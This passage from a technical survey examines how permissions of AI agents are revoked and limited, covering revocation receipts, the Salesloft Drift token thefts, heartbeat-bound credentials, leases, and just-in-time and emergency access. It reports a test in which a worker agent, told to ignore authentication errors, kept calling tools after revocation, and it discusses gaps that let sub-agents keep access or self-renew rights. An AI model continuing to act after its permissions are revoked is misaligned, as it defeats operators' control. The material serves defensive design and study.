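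The usual acknowledgement confirms less than an operator might assume. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The transmitter queues an event.
3. The receiver acknowledges the event.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that might accept the permission starts refusing it and returns a receipt.
6. No forbidden effect occurs through any of these gateways during a stated period.

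Liu and colleagues tested whether gateways, the verifiers in front of an agent's tools, enforce a revocation after a receiver has stored it. They built a system with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They revoked a permission and then replayed 225 calls that would change files or database records. When everything worked, none of the calls took effect. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the 225 calls took effect. When they restored the connection, the gateways refused every call again.

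The result was identical in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a separately built set of machines. It was consistent by design, because the affected gateways were assigned exactly 112 calls. The experiment shows that the issuer's and receiver's records can look the same whether every gateway has enforced the revocation or half of them have missed it. It doesn't estimate how often such faults happen.

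Liu and colleagues also tried this with an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini that could retry or change its plan after each result. With normal delivery, the gateways denied all 31 calls that the agent made after the revocation. With the fault, they allowed 344 calls, which caused 145 changes. The hospital's operator would therefore need a receipt from every firewall before she could treat the revocation as enforced. She would also need a complete list of firewalls, because the method covers only registered gateways.

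### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign*. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records.

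The security firm Mandiant investigated for Salesloft and found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections (Salesloft, *Trust Center*). *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

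Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reconstructed the attacker's visits from its logs. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August and returned several times to study the data. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August, three days after they revoked the tokens. Workday, another customer, also learned of it that day.

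The attacker had access to Cloudflare's data for more than four and a half days. A one-hour access token would not have allowed this by itself. The attacker must have been able to renew the token, had a longer-lived one, or kept obtaining new ones from Drift. It is unclear from the investigators' account which of these happened, because Larsen and colleagues give no token lifetimes and Cloudflare refers only to a stolen credential. A contributed article in The Hacker News specifies refresh tokens, but it also suggests that the attacker probably got them by phishing, which doesn't match Mandiant's account of the theft.

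If the attacker did have refresh tokens, shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference before 20 August, because the attacker could have renewed them each time they expired. Faster revocation wouldn't have protected Cloudflare's data either, since the export had finished three days before anyone revoked the tokens. Refresh tokens that expired after a few days might have ended the access even if nobody had detected the theft, provided the attacker couldn't steal their replacements. Customers would then have had to reapprove Drift's connection every few days.

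The case also shows that one compromised agent may require many separate cancellations. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used some of them on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the ones for Salesforce were revoked. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the client keys it managed. It couldn't do the same for API keys, so customers who had connected Drift with them had to revoke each key at the service that had issued it.

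### Keys that anyone can cancel

The stolen support cases contained further credentials that customers had pasted into messages. Cloudflare searched the text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It could replace them because it had issued them, but someone who finds another company's key may not know who issued it or how to have it cancelled.

*Keys on Doormats* (Durumeric, 2026) analysed 10 million websites and found 1,748 exposed credentials for 14 providers, including cloud and payment services. Many had been exposed for months or years.

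*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes the Open Revocable Key Standard (ORKS), which aims to have every leaked credential cancelled or being cancelled within sixty seconds of its discovery. According to OffSeq's summary of the proposal, also titled *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), each key would identify its issuer, and the issuer would publish a revocation address in a standard place. Anyone who had the key could cancel it by sending it to that address, without logging in. A security scanner, or an agent that had accidentally written its key to a public log, could then cancel the key without first finding its owner. ORKS was still a draft in September 2026.

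Ory already offers a narrower version that lets anyone holding one of its API keys revoke that key by presenting it in full. This doesn't work for the JWTs and macaroons that a client derives from a key.

Letting any holder cancel a key allows a thief to do so too, and a thief might want the disruption even though using the key can do more harm. If the intruder at the hospital found the key of the agent restoring the backups, cancelling it could be more useful than using it. ORKS therefore includes an optional quarantine mode, which temporarily restricts the key and notifies the owner before full revocation. The owner can then object, but the restrictions could still interrupt the restore.

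Meeting the sixty-second target also depends on how quickly the issuer's servers stop accepting a key. The deleted Google keys that Aikido tested kept working for at least seven minutes beyond that target. The sixty seconds start only when someone finds the leak, so ORKS also lets issuers declare short key lifetimes and restrict the network addresses from which a key works.

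## Leases and heartbeats

Early cancellation works only if somebody notices a problem and a message then reaches every verifier. A lease requires neither, because it is a permission that lapses after a fixed term unless someone renews it. A short-lived token that an agent has to keep refreshing is a simple example. Computer scientists worked out in the 1980s how long such a term should be and what each side may assume when the other stops responding. In May 2026, Deochake built on the idea to cut off whole groups of sub-agents, even at verifiers that have lost their network connection.

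### File leases

Leases began as a way to keep copies of files up to date. A workstation that reads a file often keeps a local copy to avoid asking the server each time, but the copy goes stale if somebody else changes the original. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed that the server issue a lease with each copy. For the length of the lease, say ten seconds, the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. The workstation can use its copy freely until the lease expires, and then has to renew the lease before using the copy again.

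Suppose an administrator starts to install a new version of a program while several workstations hold ten-second leases on the old one. The server requests approval from each workstation, and each discards its copy and approves, except for one that doesn't respond. The server can't determine whether that workstation has crashed or only lost its connection, but in either case the workstation may not use its copy after the lease expires. The server therefore waits for the lease to expire and then installs the new version. If the server itself crashes, it needs a record only of the longest term it had granted, and after restarting it delays all changes for that long.

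Short terms keep these waits short but cause more renewals. If a workstation reads a file $R$ times a second and can use its lease for $t_c$ seconds, each renewal serves $1 + Rt_c$ reads. Compared with asking the server at every read, the traffic therefore falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+Rt_c}$$

The usable term $t_c$ is a little shorter than the term the server grants, because the workstation has to subtract the time the lease took to arrive and an allowance for differences between clocks. On the V operating system Gray and Cheriton measured an $R$ of 0.864, so a ten-second lease cuts this traffic to about 1/9.64, or 10%. By their estimate, total server traffic would fall by 27%, to a level only 4.5% above that of leases that never expire. Terms longer than ten seconds had little left to gain. (The figures come from a short trace of one workstation recompiling a program. No two users wanted the same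 file, so Gray and Cheriton calculated the effect of sharing instead of observing it.)

This result doesn't carry over directly to agents. When a file lease lapses, the workstation sends one extra message and continues, whereas an agent whose permission lapses has to stop work. Gray and Cheriton could let each workstation enforce its own lease because they assumed that machines may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. An agent might keep acting after its lease expires, so the verifier has to check that the lease is still valid.

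### Doing nothing ends the permission

Jini, a Java framework for connecting services over a network, extended leases from files to any resource. Apache River's *Jini Distributed Leasing Specification* calls the usual practice of databases and file systems "infinite leasing", because they keep whatever they store until someone deletes it. A Jini lease requires "renewed proof of interest". If the holder fails to renew it, crashes or loses its connection, the lease expires without any message between the two sides. The party that granted the lease can also refuse to renew it.

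At the hospital, the operator gives the defensive agent administrative rights at two in the morning. If she forgets to revoke an ordinary grant, the agent still has those rights the next week, whereas a one-hour lease ends at three unless she renews it. Forgetting to renew the lease interrupts the defence, but somebody will notice that within minutes, while nobody notices a leftover permission until someone misuses it.

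A lease must run on a clock to ensure that a forgotten permission expires. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) instead measures an agent's lease by the number of protected actions it takes. As with other limits on use, an idle agent could then keep a forgotten permission unless the deployment adds a time limit, which the paper allows.

Gray and Cheriton also described a variation in which holders don't have to ask for renewal. For system files that every workstation reads, the server periodically broadcasts an extension of all leases. To change one of these files, the server leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the old term to end. It doesn't need a list of holders or have to contact them individually.

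### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Deochake's protocol, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), uses a similar broadcast for agents that create sub-agents. The parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and each child must present a recent one to use its own credential.

The parent has a separate key pair for this purpose, with private key $hsk$ and public key $hpk$. When it creates a child with identifier $id$, the child's credential includes $H(hpk \,\|\, id)$, where $H$ is a hash function, which ties the child to one parent. The verifiers store $hpk$ in advance. The scheme then uses three algorithms.

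The parent runs the first. It divides time into numbered intervals, or epochs, of length $\Delta_h$. In each epoch it computes the number $e$ and signs it together with its public key:

$$e = \lfloor t/\Delta_h \rfloor, \qquad \sigma_h = \mathrm{Sign}(hsk,\; H(hpk \,\|\, e))$$

The child runs the second when it makes a request. The verifier sends it a random challenge $c$, and the child uses its own private key to sign $c$, $e$ and $\sigma_h$ together. The fresh challenge prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

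The verifier runs the third, and accepts the request only if all of these hold:

1. The current epoch number exceeds $e$ by no more than $W_{max}/\Delta_h$, where $W_{max}$ is the maximum age of a heartbeat.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The value $H(hpk \,\|\, id)$ in the credential matches this parent and this child.
4. The child's signature is valid.

The verifier needs only a stored key and a clock, so if the clinic's firewall loses its link to the identity server, it can still refuse the hospital's sub-agents once their parent's heartbeats stop. Neither self-contained tokens nor introspection can do this. To cut off all twelve sub-agents, the operator only has to stop the parent, without contacting them or any firewall.

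### The 41-second bound

Suppose the parent stops at time $t_r$. Its last heartbeat carries the epoch number $e_r = \lfloor t_r/\Delta_h \rfloor$. A verifier whose clock reads $t_v$ accepts this heartbeat as long as

$$\lfloor t_v/\Delta_h \rfloor - e_r \le W_{max}/\Delta_h$$

If $W_{max}$ is a whole number of intervals, this holds until $t_v$ reaches $\Delta_h e_r + \Delta_h + W_{max}$. Since $\Delta_h e_r$ can't be later than $t_r$, the verifier refuses the child by $t_r + \Delta_h + W_{max}$ on its own clock. A clock that runs $\varepsilon$ behind adds that much again:

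$$W_z \le W_{max} + \Delta_h + \varepsilon = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 \text{ seconds}$$

For example, suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 05:00:00. The verifier accepts it for the rest of that ten-second interval and for the next three, until 05:00:40. The window is therefore 40 seconds if the operator stops the parent just after it signs, and 31 seconds if she stops it at 05:00:09. If the verifier's clock is one second slow, the maximum rises to 41 seconds. The window doesn't include the time she needs to discover the problem and stop the parent.

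### Deochake's tests

Deochake ran all the tests of his own protocol. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, and most measurements came from a single Apple workstation, with long-distance networks simulated in software. He describes the code as open source, but the paper gives no link to it.

In Deochake's five-worker test, agents with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds after their orchestrator stopped. Workers with HBHC made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the whole difference comes from how long they kept making calls. The theoretical limit for HBHC was 20 seconds in that test, but Deochake's recommended settings allow 40, enough time for about 160 calls at the same rate.

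He describes the gain as a ninetyfold reduction, which is 3,600 seconds divided by 40. The same division gives 7.5 for five-minute certificates and 1.5 for one-minute tokens, so very short tokens come close to HBHC when the issuer is reachable. HBHC has a larger advantage at verifiers that can't reach anyone. In a test of this with two-second intervals, a child that lost its connection after receiving one heartbeat could authenticate until that heartbeat was four epochs (eight seconds) old, as the formula predicts.

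In another test, a worker was instructed to ignore authentication errors and keep calling its tools. With only a guardrail (a filter on the model's inputs and outputs) in place, the worker made 20 calls after revocation. Under HBHC, it still attempted ten calls, but the services refused them all. The refusals don't depend on how well the model resists such instructions, because the check happens outside the model.

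Deochake also built a hierarchy of 49 agents with one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After he killed the root, the other 48 agents lost access within the 20-second limit. The slowest coordinators and workers took 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-workers took 15.4. In a smaller three-level test, a grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated bound of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass. Measurement delay could explain the extra 0.16 seconds, but he doesn't discuss it.

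Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 epochs to find out how often lost messages would stop legitimate agents. With 10% of heartbeats lost, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. He explains the low rate by noting that a child has to miss four heartbeats in a row, which has a probability of $0.1^4$, or 0.01%. Both rates are small, but the one he measured is 15 times higher, so his explanation doesn't account for it. If each child made one attempt per epoch, the simulation produced about 15 wrongful refusals, but by his explanation we would expect one.

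### A middle agent that keeps signing

In the 49-agent test, a worker's parent is a coordinator, not the root, and the printed algorithm has the verifier check only that parent's heartbeat. If somebody kills the root but a coordinator keeps running its signing loop, the coordinator's heartbeats stay fresh, and the algorithm as printed still accepts its workers.

Revocation could reach the workers if each coordinator stopped signing when it no longer received heartbeats from above, but the delays would add up. A coordinator could sign for up to 40 seconds after the root stopped, and its last heartbeat would remain valid for up to 40 more, so sub-workers three levels down might keep access for two minutes. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* allows a similar delay in a design based on refreshed tokens, where the delay depends on the depth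 of the delegation tree. This arrangement also relies on the coordinator's software to stop itself, whereas Deochake claims that his bound holds whether or not sub-agents, which include coordinators, cooperate.

Alternatively, each request could carry a heartbeat from every ancestor, and the verifier could check them all. Deochake probably means this, since his limitations section gives the overhead as one signature per level of the hierarchy. In the test, all three levels lost access at about the same time, which fits this design but would also happen if every parent stopped signing together. Anyone who implemented the algorithm as printed would protect children, but not grandchildren whose own parent was still running.

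*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) avoids the problem with a central ledger that records every agent's full line of ancestors. To revoke an agent, the operator adds it to a list, and the ledger rejects new actions by anything descended from it. Nobody has to find the descendants or rely on intermediate agents. But every protected action has to pass through the ledger, so a clinic that loses its connection can't authorize any.

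The printed algorithms have a similar gap when a parent cuts off a single child. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending that child heartbeats, but a heartbeat contains nothing specific to a child, so the same one works for all its siblings. The method therefore assumes that no heartbeat reaches the excluded child, which is hard to guarantee when the parent broadcasts them or agents forward them to each other. The parent could sign a separate heartbeat for each child. Deochake measured about 0.05 milliseconds per heartbeat, so 1,000 children would take about a twentieth of a second in each interval.

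### Stolen keys, slow clocks and heartbeats made in advance

HBHC assumes that only the parent can sign its heartbeats. An attacker who obtained the signing key could keep sending heartbeats indefinitely, even after the parent was stopped. The verifiers would have to delete the stored public key, and the instruction to do so would have to reach them over the network. Deochake acknowledges this and recommends keeping the private key in a secure enclave, hardware that uses a key without revealing it. An enclave prevents copying but may not prevent misuse, because the parent's ordinary software has to request a signature every ten seconds, and compromised software could presumably keep doing so. The operator has to be able to stop the software or disable the enclave.

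The protocol also depends on every verifier performing the new check. Deochake suggests giving the underlying tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, since the heartbeats now limit their use. But ordinary JWT software ignores fields it doesn't recognise. If the hospital updated all its firewalls except one, that one would accept a sub-agent's token for a day after revocation, instead of an hour with the old tokens. Keeping the one-hour expiry until every verifier had been updated would avoid this.

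The window lengthens when the verifier's clock is behind. Deochake measured 70 seconds with the clock 30 seconds behind. A clock that runs ahead makes heartbeats look older than they are, which shortens the window and eventually shuts out legitimate agents. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry. A workstation with a slow clock might use a lease that had already expired by the server's clock, while one with a fast clock only renewed its leases too often.

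Deochake reports that his software rejects heartbeats dated in the future, but the printed algorithm checks only whether a heartbeat is too old, so one dated tomorrow would pass today. An outsider couldn't forge such a heartbeat, but a parent with a badly wrong clock could produce one by accident. Rejecting every future-dated heartbeat would also cause problems, because a verifier whose clock was 15 seconds slow would refuse the newest heartbeats from a healthy parent.

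Parents may also deliberately sign future heartbeats. Deochake suggests this for planned disconnections, so that children can keep working while they can't reach the parent. However, a child that holds ten minutes of heartbeats keeps its access for at least ten minutes after the parent is stopped. Deochake says this doesn't weaken safety because the operator can still replace the heartbeat key. But replacing the key requires a message to every verifier, which heartbeats were meant to make unnecessary. Elsewhere he is more cautious and advises that the supply cover only a small multiple of $W_{max}$.

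### Who renews the lease

Gray and Cheriton observed that a workstation can avoid delays by renewing its leases before they expire, but that an idle workstation will then keep renewing leases on files nobody is reading. This wastes some traffic when the leases are on files, but it removes the reason for having a lease when they are on permissions. An agent or script that renews its own administrative rights every 50 minutes has standing access, which is access that exists whether or not a task needs it.

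HBHC has this weakness too, because the parent signs heartbeats in an automatic loop. A heartbeat proves that the parent's software is running and can use its key, but not that any person still wants the work done. HBHC therefore deals with sub-agents that outlive their parent, but not with a parent that keeps running after its operator has left. At five o'clock, with the intruder gone, the defensive agent is still signing heartbeats, and its sub-agents keep their rights until somebody stops the defensive agent.

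Jini lets a renewal service renew leases for clients that switch themselves off between tasks and can't renew anything in the meantime. Apache River's *Jini Lease Renewal Service Specification* requires the service to offer this help under a lease too, because a service that renewed forever could "subvert the leasing model". The service can wake a client shortly before that lease ends, and the client then decides whether to continue. Each client also sets a final time for every lease the service renews on its behalf, after which the service stops renewing it.

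The hospital could combine a short inner lease with a longer outer one. A script might renew the sub-agents' five-minute leases automatically until six o'clock, and only the operator could extend that limit. The issuer would have to enforce the limit, because the agent may have gone wrong. In Jini the client alone chooses the limit, which is reasonable when the client is managing its own storage.

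Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose making successive renewals use up a limited budget faster. An agent has a small permanent set of permissions and leases any others from the issuer. More powerful permissions get shorter leases, in their example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each lease draws on the budget by the minute, at a higher rate if the agent has made other requests recently, and the budget refills over time. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all the leased permissions without needing the agent's cooperation. Requests that exceed the budget go to the owner.

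The proposal is untested, but its example figures show how it would affect automatic renewal. The budget holds 600 units and regains 5 a minute. A lease to write to one code repository uses 9 units a minute at first. If a script renewed it every 20 minutes, the rate would rise and exhaust a full budget after about 100 minutes, and the sixth request would go to the owner. A lease to read one private repository uses 3 units a minute. If the script renewed it every hour, the rate would settle at about 3.3 units a minute, less than the budget regains, so the script could keep the lease indefinitely. A lower refill rate would stop the script, but it would also stop more legitimate work.

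Parkinson and colleagues suggest that when an agent leases the same permission in task after task, the system should ask the owner whether to make it permanent. If the owner agrees, the change is made openly and a person is responsible for it. They note that frequent use shows a need for the permission but doesn't show that holding it all the time is safe.

### When heartbeats stop by accident

HBHC fails closed. A verifier that receives no fresh heartbeat refuses the request, and it can't tell whether the operator stopped the parent or a cable failed. With the recommended settings, a healthy group of agents loses all access after 40 seconds without heartbeats. Deochake calls this unacceptable for mission-critical work and suggests several ways to make it less likely. The table shows his simulated refusal rates with 10% of heartbeats lost, next to the worst-case window that the formula gives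 with accurate clocks:

| Setting | Wrongly refused | Worst-case window |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum age 10 s | 1.11% | 20 s |
| Maximum age 30 s | 0.15% | 40 s |
| Maximum age 30 s, three heartbeats in advance | 0.01% | 70 s |
| Maximum age 30 s, two delivery routes | 0.01% | 40 s |

A second delivery route looks like the best choice, since it reduces wrong refusals without lengthening the window. But the simulation treats each loss as independent, and real failures often aren't. For example, two routes that share a switch both fail when the switch does. Deochake found a related problem when he simulated 100 agents forwarding heartbeats to one another. With three randomly chosen contacts each, about 11% of the agents had no path to the parent, so verifiers refused them however reliable the links were. Five contacts each removed the problem in that simulation.

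Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that credentials that expire quickly don't suit long-running agents. Some lapses also prevent their own repair. Apache River's renewal specification describes a service that wakes only when a client calls it. If its directory entry lapses while it sleeps, new clients can't find it, and it may never wake again. The hospital could create the same problem by assigning a sub-agent to repair the network link that carries the sub-agent's own heartbeats.

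An attacker can stop the agents in a system that fails closed by interrupting the heartbeats. Deochake considers the system safe when an attacker cuts the network, because nobody gains access, and that is a fair judgement for a coding assistant. He also argues that refusal is the right default where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm. But during an attack on a hospital, the intruder may want the defensive agents to stop. Parkinson and colleagues' budget has a similar weakness, because an agent under an attacker's influence could use it all up and block legitimate work.

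The hospital can set different limits for different systems and actions. Gray and Cheriton let the server set a different term for each file and workstation. In HBHC the verifier decides how old a heartbeat may be, so different systems could apply different limits to the same heartbeat. The staff directory could refuse account lockouts once the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old, because a rogue sub-agent could lock out the whole night shift in less than a minute. The backup system could allow restores until the heartbeat is ten minutes old if it kept the data each restore replaced, so that the operator could reverse a bad one. It would still apply the 30-second limit to deleting backups.

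## Just-in-time and emergency access

A lease limits how long an agent keeps a permission. Just-in-time access also controls when the agent gets it. The agent starts without the permission and requests it when a task needs it. In an emergency there may be no time to wait for approval, so some organisations let people take access first and justify it afterwards. Researchers and auditors have found that health care staff often use emergency access for routine work, and that many organisations never review that use.

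### The cycle of a grant

Suppose the hospital keeps some servers in Google's cloud, and its defensive agent needs to change a firewall rule there. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a system for such requests. An administrator first sets up an entitlement, which lists who can request access, which roles they can receive and for how long, whether they must give a reason, and who has to approve. A grant then goes through seven steps:

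1. The agent requests a role. It can ask for less than the entitlement allows.
2. It gives a reason, such as the number of a support ticket.
3. A person or a program approves or denies the request. If nobody answers within 24 hours, the request expires.
4. The system adds the role to the resource's access policy, with a condition that limits it to the approved period.
5. The agent changes the firewall rule.
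6. The system removes the role when the period ends, or earlier if the agent gives it up.
7. An administrator uses the logs to check who had the role, when, for what reason and with whose approval.

The stated reason helps only if somebody checks it. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes a setting that requires a ticket number, but the system doesn't check the number against any ticketing system. Google lets administrators appoint software, including an AI agent, as an approver and suggests having it look up the ticket. The lookup can confirm that the ticket exists, but it is harder to judge whether the task needs the role.

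The two companies also differ on approval. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* describes a preview feature that allows up to two rounds of approval, each requiring as many as five people. A single denial ends the request. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, but its *Lab 26*, a training exercise, explains that the first one to respond decides. The second approver therefore makes it more likely that someone is available but doesn't add a second check.

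In Google's system, an administrator can set the maximum length of a grant from 30 minutes to seven days. For roles in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, the range is one to 24 hours. One of the hospital's sub-agents might exist for only 20 minutes, so a grant could outlast it even under the lowest of these maximums.

A grant may also end later than its stated time. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* warns that removing a role takes time to spread through the system. Google also warns that Privileged Access Manager might not work as expected if something else edits the same entries in the access policy. Terraform, a tool that configures cloud resources from a written description, can overwrite those entries unless administrators configure it not to.

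Removing a role doesn't necessarily close a connection that the agent opened while it had the role. Google's overview describes changes to the access policy and doesn't mention open sessions. If a service checks the policy at every request, the agent's next request fails. If it checks only when a session starts, the agent can continue until it disconnects, so the operator must also close the session.

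### Zero standing privilege

Zero standing privilege means that no person or agent keeps a powerful permission between tasks. Suppose the defensive agent needs administrative rights for three hours in a 30-day month. With standing access, it would also have them for the other 717 hours, and so would anyone who took control of it.

Roy Katmor, who runs a security company, says in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) that agents accumulate permissions well beyond their original job because their accounts fall outside the usual reviews. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but NIST also observes that just-in-time access is not yet used everywhere.

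The word "zero" is a little misleading, because the agent still has a lasting right to request access. Microsoft calls such a user "eligible" for a role, rather than "active" in it. If activation requires no approval, an attacker who controls an eligible agent can activate the role too. Google Cloud recommends letting agents "self-elevate" for automated tasks, which still has advantages over standing access because each activation leaves a record and expires automatically. But to stop the agent from activating another grant, an operator has to remove its eligibility as well as revoke the current grant, much as she has to cancel a refresh token along with the access token.

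The system that makes the grants also needs standing power to change access policies, so an attacker who took it over could grant any role it manages. One such system is probably easier to protect than several hundred agents, but the hospital still has to include that power when it counts its standing privileges.

### Access without approval

Emergency access is often called break-glass access, after the pane people break to reach a fire alarm. It lets a user skip the approval step, but using it triggers an alert and a later review. Google suggests creating an entitlement that selected emergency responders can activate without approval, with or without a stated reason.

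The software company Emarsys uses Google's system this way. According to its *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, staff need approval from peers or managers during business hours but get full access without approval during on-call hours, always for a limited time. As written, this rule depends on the time of day and not on whether there is an emergency, so a routine request during on-call hours gets less scrutiny than an urgent one during business hours.

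A clinician who opens a patient record in an emergency through Patients Know Best keeps access until logging out, rather than for a fixed time, according to *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*. The organisation's privacy officer receives a report, and the patient, if registered, receives an email. Ending access at logout may suit a doctor who logs out at the end of a shift, but an agent may run for weeks without logging out.

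### What health care has measured

*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues) describes a Portuguese hospital that restricted reports containing genetic information to a group of 11 doctors. Anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and could turn back or give a reason and continue. Over 15 weeks in 2009, people outside the group made 385 attempts, turning back in 177 (46%) and continuing in 208 (54%).

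The warning seems to have deterred many people, although Farinha and colleagues note that some may have mistaken it for an error and tried several times. The most common reason for continuing was urgency. Other users wrote that they should already have been in the authorised group. The system sent each user's superior a weekly summary, but the study did not determine whether the superiors followed up.

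If the ordinary rules are too narrow, people will use the emergency route for everyday work. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's logs and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely for them to be exceptional. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were uninformative. The informative reasons helped show which needs the hospital should meet through ordinary access. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves, opening roughly half of 100,000 patient records this way.

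Emergency access was much rarer in My Health Record, Australia's national system of patient summaries. The national audit office (ANAO) reported in 2019 that it had risen from 80 uses in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1% of all accesses. Much of the difference is probably because the ordinary rules let any registered organisation treating a patient open the record by default, and patients had set an access code on only 0.1% of records.

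Only 8.2% of the emergency uses involved a record whose patient had restricted access, and ANAO concluded that only these used the function as intended. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Appendix A Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020) still requires a justification for the other 92%, because staff cannot tell beforehand whether a patient has hidden documents. For the same reason, the 92% does not measure misuse, though it does suggest that staff mostly used the override when they did not need it.

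The agency asked for a written explanation of every emergency use, but ANAO found that some organisations never replied. Some replies indicated possible breaches of the law, but neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of them to the privacy regulator.

That regulator later surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies whose use of emergency access in 2022 already appeared in the agency's logs. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024) reports that 145 (65%) of the 222 organisations that answered the relevant question said they had not used emergency access that year. Only 28% of respondents recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. The sample included no public hospitals, so these rates may not apply to them. Few respondents gave only unauthorised reasons for their use, but an organisation that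 doesn't know about its emergency accesses can't report whether they were proper.

Slow procedures also lead people to use emergency access. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, describes nurses overriding the cabinets' controls and bypassing the pharmacist's check when the need wasn't urgent. Queues at the cabinets were one suggested cause, and some researchers recommended writing prescriptions sooner so that nurses had less need to override. Another remedy is to impose fewer restrictions. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises American health systems to stop requiring the break-the-glass procedure for every employee's own patient record and to keep it for employees who have asked for the restriction.

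These findings apply only partly to agents. The Portuguese warning, to the extent it worked, deterred people who might have to explain themselves to a superior. An agent doesn't face disciplinary action, and a language model can write a plausible reason for any request. The hospital therefore can't rely on deterrence and needs limits that the issuer enforces, such as a maximum number of emergency activations before a person has to step in. But agents may be easier to review, since software can compare every logged action with the stated reason.

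### Approval by habit

Suppose each of the hospital's twelve sub-agents requests one new permission every ten minutes, for a total of 72 requests an hour. If the operator needs a minute to judge each one, she has 72 minutes of work every hour and no time left to deal with the intruder. She can let the requests queue, which delays the defence, or approve them without reading them properly.

NIST expects people to start approving agents' requests without reviewing them, a problem it calls consent fatigue. It compares the requests to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner approves one. Users can develop the same habit without any attacker if an agent asks too often. NIST offers no measurements of this for agents, but the Australian and Norwegian figures make it plausible that people treat a safeguard as a formality when it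 gets in the way of their work.

Approval by habit also weakens the later review. The log records that a person approved the request, so a reviewer may assume that the approver actually evaluated it. NIST argues that this undermines the accountability that human approval was supposed to provide.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person reviews the agent's intended actions together. The operator could approve blocking addresses outside the hospital's network as one plan, and get a separate request only when a sub-agent tries to block an internal address. The plan has to state its limits precisely, because a vague one amounts to blanket approval.

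A second agent could act as approver and keep up with any number of requests. But if both agents run on the same model, a log entry that misleads one may also mislead the other. It is safer to have an automated approver check facts, such as whether a ticket is open and covers the named server, and send anything that requires judgement to a person.

### How long a grant should last

Short grants leave less unused access behind, but they interrupt long tasks and produce more requests that people approve by habit. Long grants avoid the interruptions but last longer than the agent needs them. Choosing between them is harder because no one can predict how long an agent's task will take.

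A simple model shows the size of the trade-off. Let tasks have an average length $m$ and follow an exponential distribution, so that most are short, a few are very long, and the time a task has already taken tells nothing about how much remains. If each grant lasts $G$ and somebody renews it at once whenever the task is unfinished, the expected number of grants per task is

$$E[N] = \frac{1}{1-e^{-G/m}}$$

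The average access left over when the task finishes is $G\,E[N] - m$. For tasks that take an hour on average, this gives:

| Grant length | Renewal requests per 100 tasks | Average access left over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 352 | 8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 58 | 35 minutes |
| 4 hours | 2 | 3 hours |
| 24 hours | 0 | 23 hours |

With 15-minute grants, people would have to answer 352 requests to continue work that had already been approved. They would say yes to most of them, and so get into the habit of approving requests. A script that renews grants automatically would remove the interruptions, but also the human decision. With 24-hour grants, nobody would have to renew anything, but a typical agent would keep its rights for almost a day after finishing.

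The dispute matters much less if agents give up their grants when they finish. Google's system allows this, and Google suggests that organisations recommend it to their users. In Santos-Grueiro's test with coding agents, withdrawing each grant at the end of its subtask didn't reduce task success. When grants end this way, the maximum length matters mainly for agents that crash, are taken over by an attacker or don't notice that they have finished. If agents reliably end their grants early, a maximum of four hours might be reasonable for reading logs. For deleting backups, a maximum of 15 minutes is probably better, even if it causes a few interruptions.

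Interrupting an agent can itself do damage, however. If a grant expires halfway through a database restore, the hospital may end up with an unusable database. Before starting, the agent should check whether the remaining time is likely to be enough, and request more if it isn't.

### Ending the hospital's emergency grant

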